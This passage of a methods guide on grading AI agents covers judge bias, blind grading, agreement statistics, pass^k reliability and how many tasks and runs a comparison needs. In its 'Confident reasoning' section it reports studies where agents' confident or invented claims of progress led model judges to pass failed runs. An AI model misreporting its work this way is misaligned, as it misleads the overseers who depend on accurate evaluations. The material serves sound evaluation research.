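The paper's headline figure is "up to 40%". Across individual pairs of judge and dataset, the figure ranges from 3% to 77%, but the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. The study had no second round without the note to show how many verdicts change by chance, so the note may not explain every reversal. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76%, but would have been the least accurate, at 47%, if every note had pointed away from the truth. A judge's ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how it responds to a hint.

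Three people then read 97 of the reversals and compared each judge's work with and without the note. They found three mechanisms:

- In 73% of cases, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note (over-trust). One judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records correctly, then failed the run because the expert had.
- In 18%, the judge stopped investigating at the first sign that fitted the note (under-investigation).
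- In 9%, the judge invented evidence or a requirement that the task never set (hallucination).

Even a note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run reversed 11% of correct verdicts, averaged over judges and datasets.

With Sonnet 4.6, one line warning the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected from 30% to 12%. Across all four judges, about a third of such corrections came from better investigation, so Brown and colleagues argue that judges should learn to weigh a hint against the evidence rather than simply have it hidden from them. That is sensible in everyday use, where an earlier review may contain real information. In a comparison of two agents, however, a hint that accompanies one arm makes errors unequal between the arms, so removing it is safer.

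The wording of the grading instructions matters for the same reason. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 had to mark which kinds of error a failed trajectory contained. When told in a note that an expert had found all of them, it marked 46% to 65% of the kinds it would otherwise have left blank. When only asked to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. The airline's instructions should therefore ask whether the agent charged a second fee, without mentioning that this agent tends to.

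### Confident reasoning

An agent's own writing can mislead a judge in the same way. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two web-browsing agents built on GPT-5 mini that differed only in their instructions for how to reason. One described problems plainly, while the other wrote confidently and treated any problem as minor. Across 50 tasks, their true success rates were nearly identical, but two model judges overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

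Instructions about style might also have changed what the agents did, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 800 finished trajectories. They rewrote the reasoning and kept every action and screenshot the same. When they added invented progress, such as a claim that the site had confirmed the right date, the share of failed trajectories that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V graded as successes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. The share rose by 5 to 10 points when they made the text sound more competent without adding claims.

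Telling judges not to trust the agent's reasoning again helped only partly, reducing the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. Judges that were less affected by the rewriting also tended to miss more real successes. All the judges were older models, so current ones may be harder to fool.

This matters for the airline because training can change how an agent writes as well as what it does. If the reward came from a model judge, training may have reinforced a confident tone. Graders would then be more likely to pass the new agent's failures than the control agent's, as in the example with 10% and 20%.

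### Self-preference and length

Model judges tend to favour agents built on models from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of four judges gave its largest advantage to its own family. *GAUGE* (2026) found that a Claude judge favoured Claude agents over others by 0.75 points more than a GPT judge did, on a seven-point scale. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cautions that a simple gap of this kind can reflect both bias and real differences in quality.

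The bias doesn't always change a study's conclusion. The two judges in *GAUGE* still ranked the agents in almost the same order. In *CAREBench* (2026), which tests models on risks to children, comparisons between models were stable whichever judge the researchers used, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

The airline's agents share a base model, so a judge's preference for its own model family should affect them about equally. The preference could still favour one arm if the new agent learned from another model's demonstrations and picked up its style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them, so a resemblance in style may be enough to trigger the preference.

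Length is a more likely problem, because an agent that checks bookings after a timeout produces longer trajectories. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested for length preference by adding repeated sentences to good answers, which made them longer and worse. A small judge model chose the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. The sample is small, but the test is easy to repeat with any judge.

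### A judge that agrees with itself

Giving the same verdict twice is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, though developers sometimes offer it as a defence. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and had GPT-4.1 mini judge each one twice from the transcript. The two verdicts matched in 98.2% of cases, but the judge agreed with the benchmark's own score in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

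The benchmark isn't always right either, so two people graded whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the 2,160 runs. When weighted to represent all the runs, their labels matched the benchmark's score in 82% of cases and the judge's verdict in 58%. Most of the judge's errors were failed runs that it marked as passes.

The worst of these were forbidden changes, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The human graders confirmed 11 in the sample. Im then gave several judges the full transcripts, with and without the policy.

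| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |

The program checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had occurred. It can't distinguish the right change from a wrong one, but it caught every forbidden change without reading the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol also caught them all once it had the policy, but it then marked most of the correct runs as failures, a problem that testing only on bad runs would have missed.

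### Human judges

Human graders also make errors, and these can differ between arms. Someone who reads all the control agent's trajectories first will be more tired when they read the new agent's. Because of hindsight bias, someone who knows that a run ended badly may see an obvious mistake in a step that looked reasonable at the time. A developer who trained the new agent may give it the benefit of the doubt.

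Grading trajectories in random order spreads the judges' fatigue across both arms, and hiding which agent produced each trajectory limits the effect of their expectations. Hindsight is harder to prevent, but judges can assess each decision from the trajectory up to that point, before they see how the run ended.

Even careful graders disagree. Im's two graders worked from the same policy document but disagreed about at least one of three questions in 62 of the 120 runs. They agreed in only 65% of runs on whether the agent had followed the policy. They then met, decided to judge by the state at the end of the conversation, and independently graded that question again, which raised agreement to 74%. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the three people who sorted the reversed verdicts all chose the same mechanism in 76% of cases.

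The reviewers for *SSCBench* did much better at the narrower task of finding the first step where the agent used the affected information. When all three found such a step, they chose the same one in 114 of 115 runs. The researchers had already defined what counted as a use and as evidence in each case. Judges in RetryRealistic also agreed far more often once they had the known answers to compare with.

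Suppose an agent misreads a timeout as a success, then skips the booking lookup that would have revealed the mistake. Two reasonable judges could name different errors as the cause. They are more likely to agree if the form asks whether the agent treated the timeout as a success, whether it looked up the booking afterwards, and at which steps. The researchers can then use the same rule to classify the failures in both arms.

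### A protocol for blind grading

The airline's developers could proceed in this order:

1. Remove arm names, model names, run dates, file paths and marks of style such as a characteristic greeting. Where the question allows it, remove the agent's reasoning and closing message too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels alone can bias a model judge, in either direction.
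2. Mix the arms in random order, and start a fresh session for each trajectory if the judge is a model.
3. Calibrate the judges on a few trajectories that will not count towards the result, and settle the definitions there.
4. Have two judges grade each trajectory independently.
5. Give disagreements to another judge who is also blind to the arm, and keep the original grades.
6. Mix in runs whose outcome is already known, both good and bad, from both arms.
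7. Calculate agreement and error rates separately for each arm.
8. Once the grades are final, ask the judges to guess which arm each trajectory came from.

The human review in *SSCBench* is a good model for most parts of blind grading. Three reviewers first practised on five trajectories, then each independently labelled 120 others, sampled across the faults and models. The researchers hid the model, the experimental condition and all automatic labels from them. If the three disagreed on a label, even two to one, a fourth reviewer decided it. The researchers then used the final labels to check the automatic ones, and the two agreed in 111 of the 120 runs on whether the agent had adopted the fault.

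The reviewers still saw the agents' own messages, and the paper reports no test of whether reviewers could recognise a model from its messages. It also reports agreement only for the whole sample, not for each model. A comparison of two agents would need both that test and the agreement figures for each model.

The runs with known outcomes are the most useful part of the protocol because they let the developers measure the judge's errors directly. The developers can get many of these runs from the end-state check without extra work. They give the judge some runs whose database result they already know, hide that result, and count how many of the failed runs the judge passes in each arm.

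The developers can also damage good trajectories on purpose. KC describes nine ways to do this, such as changing an argument in a tool call, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or cutting the trajectory off halfway, but it gives no results for judges grading the damaged trajectories. The developers should damage trajectories from both arms in the same ways, since the judge may react differently to the new agent's writing.

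The developers need many of these runs. If the judge passes 10 of 100 known failures from one arm and 20 of 100 from the other, the 95% interval for the difference is +0.2 to +19.8 percentage points. With only 40 known failures from each arm, at the same rates, the interval would include zero.

### Testing whether the blinding held

If judges guess the arm correctly more than half the time, the blinding may have failed, or they may just be assuming that good runs come from the new agent. Drug trials have a similar difficulty, since patients who recover tend to guess that they got the drug.

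Suppose the judges see 100 trajectories from each agent, and the new agent succeeds in 80 and the control agent in 60. A judge who expects the new agent to be better, but can't tell the two apart except by outcome, guesses "new" for every success and "control" for every failure. This judge is right about 80 of the new agent's trajectories and 40 of the control's, or 60% of the total.

The developers should therefore compare runs that had the same outcome. The judge in this example guesses "new" for every success by either agent, which shows no ability to tell the agents apart. If a judge guesses "new" for 70 of the new agent's 80 successes but only 20 of the control agent's 60, something in the trajectories reveals which agent produced them. The developers can ask the judge what it was, remove it and have new judges repeat the grading.

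### What kappa adds to raw agreement

Two judges who both pass nearly everything will usually agree, even if they grade at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two judges decide whether the airline's agent followed the policy in 100 runs.

| | Judge B: followed | Judge B: broke |
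|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: followed** | 62 | 13 |
| **Judge A: broke** | 13 | 12 |

The two judges agree on 62 + 12 = 74 of the 100 runs, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.74. Each judge says "followed" in 75% of runs. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "followed" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of runs and "broke" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.625. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.31, which means the judges' agreement is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect.

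These invented numbers are close to Im's real ones. The graders agreed on policy in 74% of runs, which gave a kappa of 0.31. They agreed in 75% of runs on whether the agent had been right to change the database or leave it alone, but kappa was 0.48 because their answers were more evenly divided between yes and no.

Kappa depends on the mix of answers, which makes it awkward for comparing arms. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. They agree in 82% of runs whatever the agent's success rate, but kappa is 0.64 if the agent succeeds in half its runs and 0.39 if it succeeds in 90%. A study should report raw agreement, kappa and the full table of answers for each arm, so that readers don't mistake a better agent's lower kappa for worse grading.

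Neither measure shows that the judges are right. Two judges who both believe an agent's closing message will agree that a silent failure is a success. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Brown and colleagues had three models vote on why the judges had reversed their verdicts, and the vote matched the human majority in 74% of cases, while the best model alone matched it in 77%. The weakest model matched it in 34%, about what guessing among three options would achieve, and sometimes helped to outvote the best one.

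### What redaction costs

Removing text from a trajectory can remove evidence. Without the agent's reasoning, a judge often can't tell whether the agent knew that the fare it quoted was out of date. The judge also needs the closing message to tell whether the agent disclosed a failure.

Grading in two passes avoids much of this. In the first pass, the judge sees only the request, the tool calls and the results, and records whether the agent did the work properly. After that grade is locked, the judge sees the reasoning and the closing message, and records what the agent noticed and claimed. The developers can also have the judge grade the work again in the second pass and count how often the grade changes in each arm. If seeing the text changes far more failures to passes for the new agent than for the control agent, the text is a source of unequal error.

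Careless redaction can make correct work look wrong. A program that deletes every date to hide when a run took place would also delete the customer's flight dates. Im describes a similar mistake in a safeguard that checked each change before the agent could make it. To save space, the safeguard gave its model only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one run the order's pending status appeared at character 950, so the model never received it and rejected a legitimate change five times. More than half of the tool results in the retail tasks were longer than 800 characters, compared with about a quarter in the airline tasks. Im later found the same kind of fault in the program that prepared transcripts for the human graders, and fixed it before they started.

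Cutting text at a fixed length could also treat the arms unequally, because an agent that looks up more bookings has more results that could be cut. The developers should check a sample of redacted trajectories from each arm against the originals to see whether the evidence for the correct grade is still there.

Another option is to have a model paraphrase every message into the same neutral style. This hides the agent's style and keeps most of the content, but a paraphrase can easily replace "the change should have gone through" with "the change went through". For an airline, that could turn an uncertain report into a false one, so someone would have to check the paraphrases too.

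Some clues to which agent produced a trajectory can't be removed without deleting the behaviour under study. If fault training taught the new agent to look up the booking after every timeout, a judge who reads enough trajectories will recognise the habit. The developers can choose judges who haven't heard what the training was meant to achieve. They can also use the known runs to check whether the judge passes failures more often when the agent made the extra lookup, and correct each arm's rate for the errors they find.

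## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

The airline's developers now have several graded runs of each task. An agent may handle a request correctly once and fail the next time, even if nothing else has changed. The developers therefore have to decide how to combine the results, and their choice can affect which agent scores best.

### Three scores from the same runs

Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, which is the ordinary success rate. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

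pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The second formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Researchers then average these estimates over tasks.

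Suppose agent A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves every task half the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% | How often does one attempt succeed? |
| pass@4 | 50% | 94% | Will at least one of four attempts succeed? |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6% | Will the same request succeed four times in a row? |

Pass@4 suits a programmer who can test four drafts and keep the best. It is of little use to an airline that may charge a fee on every attempt. Pass^4 is more useful there, but it measures the chance that one request succeeds all four times it is repeated. If four customers bring different requests drawn at random, the chance that all four succeed is 6% with either agent.

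The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be large. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for a GPT-5 agent that operates a desktop computer, so the agent solved roughly 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others.

### Noise when k is close to n

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs on a task, its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failure. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8% instead.

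Both numbers are calculated correctly. Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 80%, so its true pass^8 is 16.8%. The estimator gives 100% if all ten runs succeed, 20% if nine do, 2.2% if eight do and zero otherwise. These values average 16.8% over many sets of ten runs, but nearly three quarters of those sets give 100%, 2.2% or zero. The simpler calculation varies less but is biased upwards, averaging about 29% in this example.

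Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise, and so does setting *n* well above *k*. The developers should choose *k* before the runs, since an agent can lead on pass^2 but trail on pass^8. They should also use the same formula and *n* for both arms.

### Outcomes, steps and costs

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

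(2*p* − 1)².

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed.

The score depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail by chance. Arms with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable on this measure.

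Rabanser and colleagues also compare the steps an agent takes in different runs of a task. Distributional consistency measures whether the agent uses the same kinds of action in the same proportions. To calculate sequence consistency, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, divide by the length of the longer list, and subtract the result from 1.

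The airline's timeouts show why order matters. In one run, the agent calls the change tool, looks up the reservation, calls the change tool again and sends an email. In another, it calls the change tool twice, then looks up the reservation and sends the email. Both runs contain the same actions, so distributional consistency is 1, but the order differs, so sequence consistency is 0.5. The second run risks a double charge because the agent repeats the change before checking the reservation. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose giving more weight to differences late in a run, since an agent that is still changing its approach near the end may be in trouble.

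Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources such as time, money and tool calls varies across runs. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and raise *e* to the negative of that average. An average ratio of 0.3 gives a score of 0.74.

These measures need a rule for handling failed runs. Princeton's *Methodology* compares trajectories only between successful runs, on the grounds that failures can differ for unrelated reasons. That is reasonable for describing one agent, but training changes which runs succeed, so a comparison of two agents would cover different tasks in each arm.

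### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, files and code. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, mostly on τ-bench.

Outcome consistency was uniformly low. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy under injected faults, but rewording the instructions considerably lowered the accuracy of some. Models also became better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they would fail.

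The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for every model that supported this setting. They point out that agents may be less reliable at the higher temperatures that developers often need for good accuracy.

Current outcome consistency scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87, but they depend partly on accuracy, as the table below shows. The last column gives the lowest score mathematically possible at each accuracy, calculated using the rule that an average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average.

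| Agent on the tracker | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consistent | 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Least consistent | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The least accurate agent looks far more consistent than the one that succeeds half the time, largely because it almost always fails. Rabanser and colleagues noticed the same effect on GAIA, where some models became more consistent as tasks got harder, probably because they failed every time.

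The tracker also documents a correction to the outcome-consistency formula. The earlier version gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Outcome-consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

### When errors become permanent

A task that an agent always fails counts as much toward its consistency score as one it always completes. GPT-5.2 completes 60.3% of τ-bench's airline tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 completes 79.5% with a consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The models differ by 19 points in accuracy but only 0.03 in consistency, and neither score measures how many tasks each model always fails.

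*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking benchmark scores after the fact. The method calls a task stable if five repeated runs all fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). In one extreme case, a Gemini 3.6 Flash run had received full marks, but all five repeats scored zero. The task counted as stable because the repeats matched each other, and the original pass cleared all of the method's checks. The researchers disclose the case and note that requiring the repeats to match the original band would have removed it.

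Training could produce this pattern in the airline's agent if the agent used to retry immediately after only some timeouts and learned to do so after every one. Requests where the first call had no effect would then always succeed, and the rest would always end in a second fee. The agent would be more consistent, but it would now fail every time on some requests that it used to fail only sometimes.

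To detect this, the developers can plot one point per task, with the control agent's successes on the horizontal axis and the new agent's on the vertical. Points above the diagonal are tasks the new agent solved more often. Points along the top are tasks it always solved, and points along the bottom are tasks it never solved. A table can summarise the same information, as in this invented example where each agent attempts 100 tasks five times.

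| Control agent | New agent: always solves | New agent: sometimes solves | New agent: never solves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Sometimes solves | 26 | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Never solves | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 65 | 12 | 23 | 100 |

If the tasks in the "sometimes" groups succeed half the time on average, the success rate rises from 65% to 71%. The new agent looks much more reliable on pass^5, which rises from 40% to 65%, but pass@5 falls from 90% to 77%. Twenty-nine tasks became reliable, three became unreliable and 17 stopped succeeding at all.

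The airline might still prefer the new agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks are easier to debug and guard against than random failures. That holds if the airline can recognise in advance the requests the agent will fail and send them to staff. If the failures go unnoticed, the same kinds of customer will be wronged every time.

Labels based on five runs are also uncertain. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks will appear to change even if the agent hasn't. Sediqin and colleagues found that 25% of 87 tasks changed band between repeats with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they repeated 50 of those tasks in a separate round with the same settings, 46% changed band. The developers should collect two sets of runs from the control agent and make the same table for them, to see how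 many tasks to expect to change label without any training.

### Transitions in computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used this approach to study why agents that can solve a task once sometimes fail when they repeat it. They ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, under various conditions. They counted a task as reliable only if all three runs succeeded. For each change in conditions, they subtracted the number of tasks that stopped being reliable from the number that became reliable, and used paired tests to judge whether the difference was more than chance.

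| Model and change | pass^1 | pass^3 | Net tasks that became reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, cosmetic changes to the environment | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% | −20 |
| Kimi 2.5, clearer instructions | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | +9 |
| Kimi 2.5, up to five retries without specific feedback | 50.8% → 62.3% | 35.7% → 49.6% | +50 |
| Kimi 2.5, up to five retries with specific feedback | 50.8% → 72.7% | 35.7% → 63.4% | +100 |
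| Kimi 2.5, clearer instructions plus a plan from earlier runs | 55.5% → 56.7% | 38.2% → 43.5% | +19 |

Cosmetic changes lowered Claude's pass^3 about twice as much as its pass^1. Retries raised both scores, so pass^k needs the same control for extra attempts as an ordinary success rate does. Comparing the two kinds of retry separates the effect of feedback from that of trying again, and suggests that feedback accounted for about half of the increase in tasks Kimi completed reliably.

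The clearer instructions also made a net 48 tasks reliable for GPT-5 and 22 for Claude. The researchers used the benchmark's grading scripts to write these instructions, though they tried not to give away the solutions. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from agents doing something reasonable that the grading scripts didn't accept. If the airline's requests are ambiguous, its agent may look inconsistent when it is only interpreting them in different ways.

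The last row is the closest to a case where errors became permanent. A net 19 tasks became reliable for Kimi, but the average number of successes per task rose by only 0.036. Over OSWorld's roughly 360 tasks, that is about 13 extra successes, fewer than one for each task gained, so Kimi must have lost successes on other tasks. The net count can't show whether any tasks began to fail every time. The plans also came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, with the correct verdicts supplied, so the gain might not carry over to new tasks.

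Setting the temperature to zero, which removes randomness from the model's word choices, didn't reliably help. It made a net 20 tasks reliable for one small model, OpenCUA, but a net 20 stopped being reliable for another, Qwen3-VL-8B. In an average run, both still solved more tasks than they solved in every run. The developers should therefore test the airline's agent at the settings they will deploy, instead of assuming temperature zero will make it dependable.

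### Runs that crash

Server crashes lower pass^k more than pass@1. If 2% of runs crash and the agent succeeds in all the others, its pass@1 is 98% but its pass^8 is 85%. Excluding the crashed runs would raise both to 100%.

Whether to count crashes as failures depends on the question. They belong in an estimate of how the whole service will perform, provided the test uses the same servers as the real service, because customers lose their requests whatever caused the crash. A comparison of what two agents learned from training should count only the crashes an agent caused.

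Sediqin and colleagues exclude infrastructure failures from their repeated runs. They identify these failures from how the run ended, the text of the trajectory and usage counts, looking for signs such as exhausted credit, a dead test environment or no tool calls. This is sensible for their purpose, but in a study that injects faults, the rule might discard runs the study is meant to measure, because an injected timeout may look like a real one in the trajectory. It might also discard runs in which the agent gave up before calling any tool.

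The airline's harness should log injected faults separately, and someone who doesn't know which arm a run came from should decide whether each remaining crash was caused by the test equipment. The developers can then repeat the excluded runs under the same fault schedule until every task has its planned number of runs. Otherwise a task with four successes and one excluded crash would count as four out of four, and the agent would have had one fewer chance to fail. Publishing the number of exclusions in each arm, along with pass^k with crashes counted as failures, lets readers see whether the result depends on the exclusion rule.

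## Deciding how many tasks and runs are enough

Before the airline's developers start the test, they have to decide how many tasks to use and how many times to run each one. With too few tasks or runs, chance can produce a ten-point gain or hide a real one. The right numbers depend on where the variation in results comes from.

| Source of variation | Example for the airline's agent | What averages it out |
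|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The sample happens to contain many trips with connections | More tasks |
| The model's sampling | The agent looks up the booking in one run and calls again at once in the next | More runs or more tasks |
| Outside events | A server is slow on the day of the test | More runs, spread over time |
| The judge | The same message passes once and fails once | More runs or repeated grading |
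| The training seed | A second training run on the same data teaches a different habit | More training runs |

Averaging removes only a judge's random errors, not a bias towards one arm.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

At temperature zero, a model picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of one), so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice, repeated runs often produce different text.

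Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying batch size as the main reason that identical requests get different answers.

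Engineers can force a fixed order, but this adds overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes code that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model with an overhead of about 61.5%, which later work cut to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a fixed order could cut a server's throughput by 56%, because it slowed every other request in the batch. A fixed seed also can't keep a web page from changing or a service from timing out, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*.

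Even if runs were repeatable, the score wouldn't be more informative. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and rerunning the same questions can't reduce it.

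### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an unchanged agent's benchmark score varies between runs. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (zero and the recommended value), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories.

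The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 31.4%, but its runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, so a developer who ran it once before and once after a change that did nothing could have seen a three-point gain. The 6.0-point gap came from an agent at temperature zero. Temperature zero also lowered another agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so it can change the agent under test without making its scores predictable.

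Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one agent, the median position of the first different token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature zero. One pair of runs at temperature zero had the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

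Allowing five attempts instead of one raised success by up to 24.9 points. The paper's introduction calls this the gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but the detailed results show it is the gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 can be larger. For one agent, it was 37.4 points (52.9% against 15.5%).

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which calculates how many runs are needed for a good chance of detecting a given improvement. If a benchmark score has a standard deviation of *σ* between runs, then an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *Δ* at the 5% level requires about

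2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *Δ*)²

runs of the whole benchmark per agent. At their median *σ* of 1.5 points, that is 9 runs for a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement.

This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Researchers can use it to find how many runs they need to show that one agent is better on these tasks, but those runs won't show whether it would also be better on 500 others.

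### The standard error of a paired difference

The airline's customers will bring new requests, so the developers need a standard error that includes the choice of tasks. Suppose both agents attempt the same *T* tasks, *K* times each. Miller derives the variance of the average difference between them, in three steps:

1. On a given task, the two agents have true success rates that differ by some amount. Call the variance of this true difference across tasks *w*.
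2. *K* runs estimate each agent's true rate with some error. If *a* and *b* are the two agents' average run-to-run variances within a task, the errors add *a*/*K* + *b*/*K*. The observed difference on a randomly chosen task therefore has variance *w* + (*a* + *b*)/*K*.
3. Averaging over *T* independently chosen tasks divides the variance by *T*.

The result is

Var = (*w* + (*a* + *b*)/*K*) / *T*.

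The standard error is its square root. Step 2 assumes that the two agents' errors are independent. Using the same fault schedules in both arms can reduce the second term further.

This example uses *w* = 0.04 and *a* = *b* = 0.12. *w* would be 0.04 if, for example, the new agent gained 30 points on half the tasks and lost 10 on the other half. A task the agent completes 86% of the time has a run-to-run variance of 0.12. The last two columns give the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the 5% level.

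| Runs per task in each arm | Standard error with 100 tasks | Tasks to detect 10 points | Tasks to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points | 220 | 880 |
| 2 | 4.0 points | 126 | 503 |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 70 | 277 |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 51 | 201 |
| No limit | 2.0 points | 32 | 126 |

With 100 tasks, the standard error can't fall below 2.0 points however many times the agents run, because repeating the same tasks doesn't show how the agents would do on others. Going from one run per task to five removes most of the error that more runs can remove. After that, the developers gain more by writing new tasks.

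Researchers need *w*, *a* and *b* only for planning, and can estimate them from a pilot with at least two runs per task. Once they have the results, they can calculate one difference per task and divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of *T*, the number of tasks, to get the standard error of the mean difference.

### More tasks or more runs

If every run costs the same, spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks never makes the estimate of the average difference less precise. With 500 runs per arm and the numbers above, the standard error is 2.4 points for 500 tasks attempted once, 3.0 for 100 tasks attempted five times, and 5.0 for 20 tasks attempted 25 times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, gives the example of a single agent whose variance between tasks is five times its variance within them. For that agent,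 running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

But good tasks take work to write and check, and repeated runs may help more in other comparisons than in the airline example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions, noise between runs usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two models trained from the same starting point, the standard error from tasks was only about a sixth of that from runs. In the formula, *w* is then about (*a* + *b*)/36, so the two sources become equal only at about 36 runs per task, compared with six in the airline example.

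The airline's two trained agents also share a starting point, so their *w* might be small too, but it grows if training moves errors between tasks. A uniform gain of 10 points gives a *w* of zero. A gain of 30 points on half the tasks and a loss of 10 on the rest gives the same average gain but a *w* of 0.04. The developers should therefore treat *w* as a result in its own right, since a large value means training affected some tasks very differently from others.

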